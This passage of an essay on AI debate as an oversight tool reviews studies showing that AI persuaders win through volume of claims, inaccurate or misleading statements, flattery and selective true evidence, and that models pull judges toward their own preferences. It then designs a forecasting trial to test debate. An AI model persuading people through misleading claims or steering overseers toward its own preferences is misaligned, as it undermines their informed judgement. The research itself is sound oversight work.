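*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured what models believed, then tested them in debates and consultancies on subjective questions, which have no answer key. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. On a factual question, this would help the judge whenever the model's belief is true, but on whether the drug trial is the best use of the money, it would pull the funder towards the model's own preferences.

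### Persuasive arguments, true or not

Debate relies on good arguments persuading people more easily than bad ones, at least when both sides speak. Experiments with a single AI persuader give reasons to doubt this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Some training and prompting methods made the models more persuasive but their claims less accurate.

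*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people. In text conversations about British policy, the AI systems shifted people's agreement with a position by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, shifted it by about 8. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did.

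The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, but a board that votes the same afternoon would decide before it wore off.

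Supporters of debate can reply that these people heard only one side, and that an opponent would have pointed out the false claims. Some good evidence supports this. Khan and colleagues found that a model acting as judge got more answers right when they made debaters more persuasive, but fewer right when they made lone consultants more persuasive. In the COVID-19 trial, a lone adviser who argued against a judge's correct answer changed the judge's mind 51% of the time. After debates, 12% to 20% of judges who had started out right switched to the wrong answer, depending on how sure they had been.

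Stronger debaters may not help judges much beyond tasks where the judge can't see the text being debated. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found only a small benefit, mostly on tasks where the judge depended on the debaters for information. An opponent also needs a false claim to attack and evidence to refute it. It can show the funder that the adviser misquoted a paper, but it has no such proof against a prediction like "recruitment should go well".

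*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some idea of how often an opponent would have a false claim to attack. Human and AI persuaders argued for true and false positions, and flattery and misleading statements were both associated with successful persuasion. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement without a false one, so an opponent would usually have had a specific false claim to attack. However, the persuaders faced no opponent, and a debater who expected one would have good reason to drop the false statements and keep the misleading ones, which are harder to identify. Even the study's raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

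Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that different selections of true evidence can lead a judge to the same correct verdict. A debater can therefore win honestly and still influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which evidence to present.

Length limits probably explain part of debate's good record. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for the whole exchange, so neither side could make more claims than the other could answer. If the funder's adviser could make 37 claims in a few minutes, a critic might answer the five worst and leave the board impressed by the rest. A funder should set a length limit for both sides before the debate starts.

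### A trial on open forecasts

No judge in the trials above was asked about an event that had not happened yet. To find out whether debate improves a funder's forecasts, researchers would need several hundred questions that resolve within about a year, with the resolution criteria fixed in advance. Some questions could concern phase 3 clinical trials whose results are due, and others could concern experiments that a laboratory has planned but not run. None of the debaters, judges or organisers would know the answers.

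Each judge would start with a one-page summary that included a base rate, and give a probability. The organisers would then assign the judge at random to one of five groups:

- more time with the summary and nothing else
- the AI adviser's probability, without reasons
- the adviser's probability and its case
- the same case followed by one independent critique
- a full debate between two probabilities

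For half the questions, the organisers would have the adviser defend a number 20 points above or below its real estimate, without telling the judge. In the full debate, one side would defend the real estimate and the other the shifted one. All the written cases would have the same total word limit, so that a group couldn't do better just because it read more.

The second group matters most because AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters on many public questions, so a judge could score well by copying the adviser's number and ignoring its reasons. Arguments may add nothing or even do harm when the adviser gives its real estimate. If the number has been shifted, copying it introduces an error, and the trial would measure how much a critique or a debate reduces that error.

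The main measure would be the Brier score of the judges' final probabilities, averaged within each group and compared question by question. The organisers should also report the logarithmic score, and measure calibration separately from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If they stated a value for each project, they could ask judges whether to pay for it and see how often a debate moves a forecast past the flip point, the probability at which that decision changes.

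Such a trial has to be large, because luck decides much of each score. Suppose the right credence is 62%, and judges finish there after a debate but at 72% after hearing a lone adviser. The expected Brier scores differ by only 0.10², or 0.01. On a single question, the difference varies with the outcome by about 2 × 0.10 × √(0.62 × 0.38), or 0.097. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about

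(2.8 × 0.097 / 0.01)² ≈ 740

questions with independent outcomes. If the lone adviser misled judges by 20 points, about 185 would be enough. While they waited for results, the organisers could score the judges against the forecasts of an independent panel.
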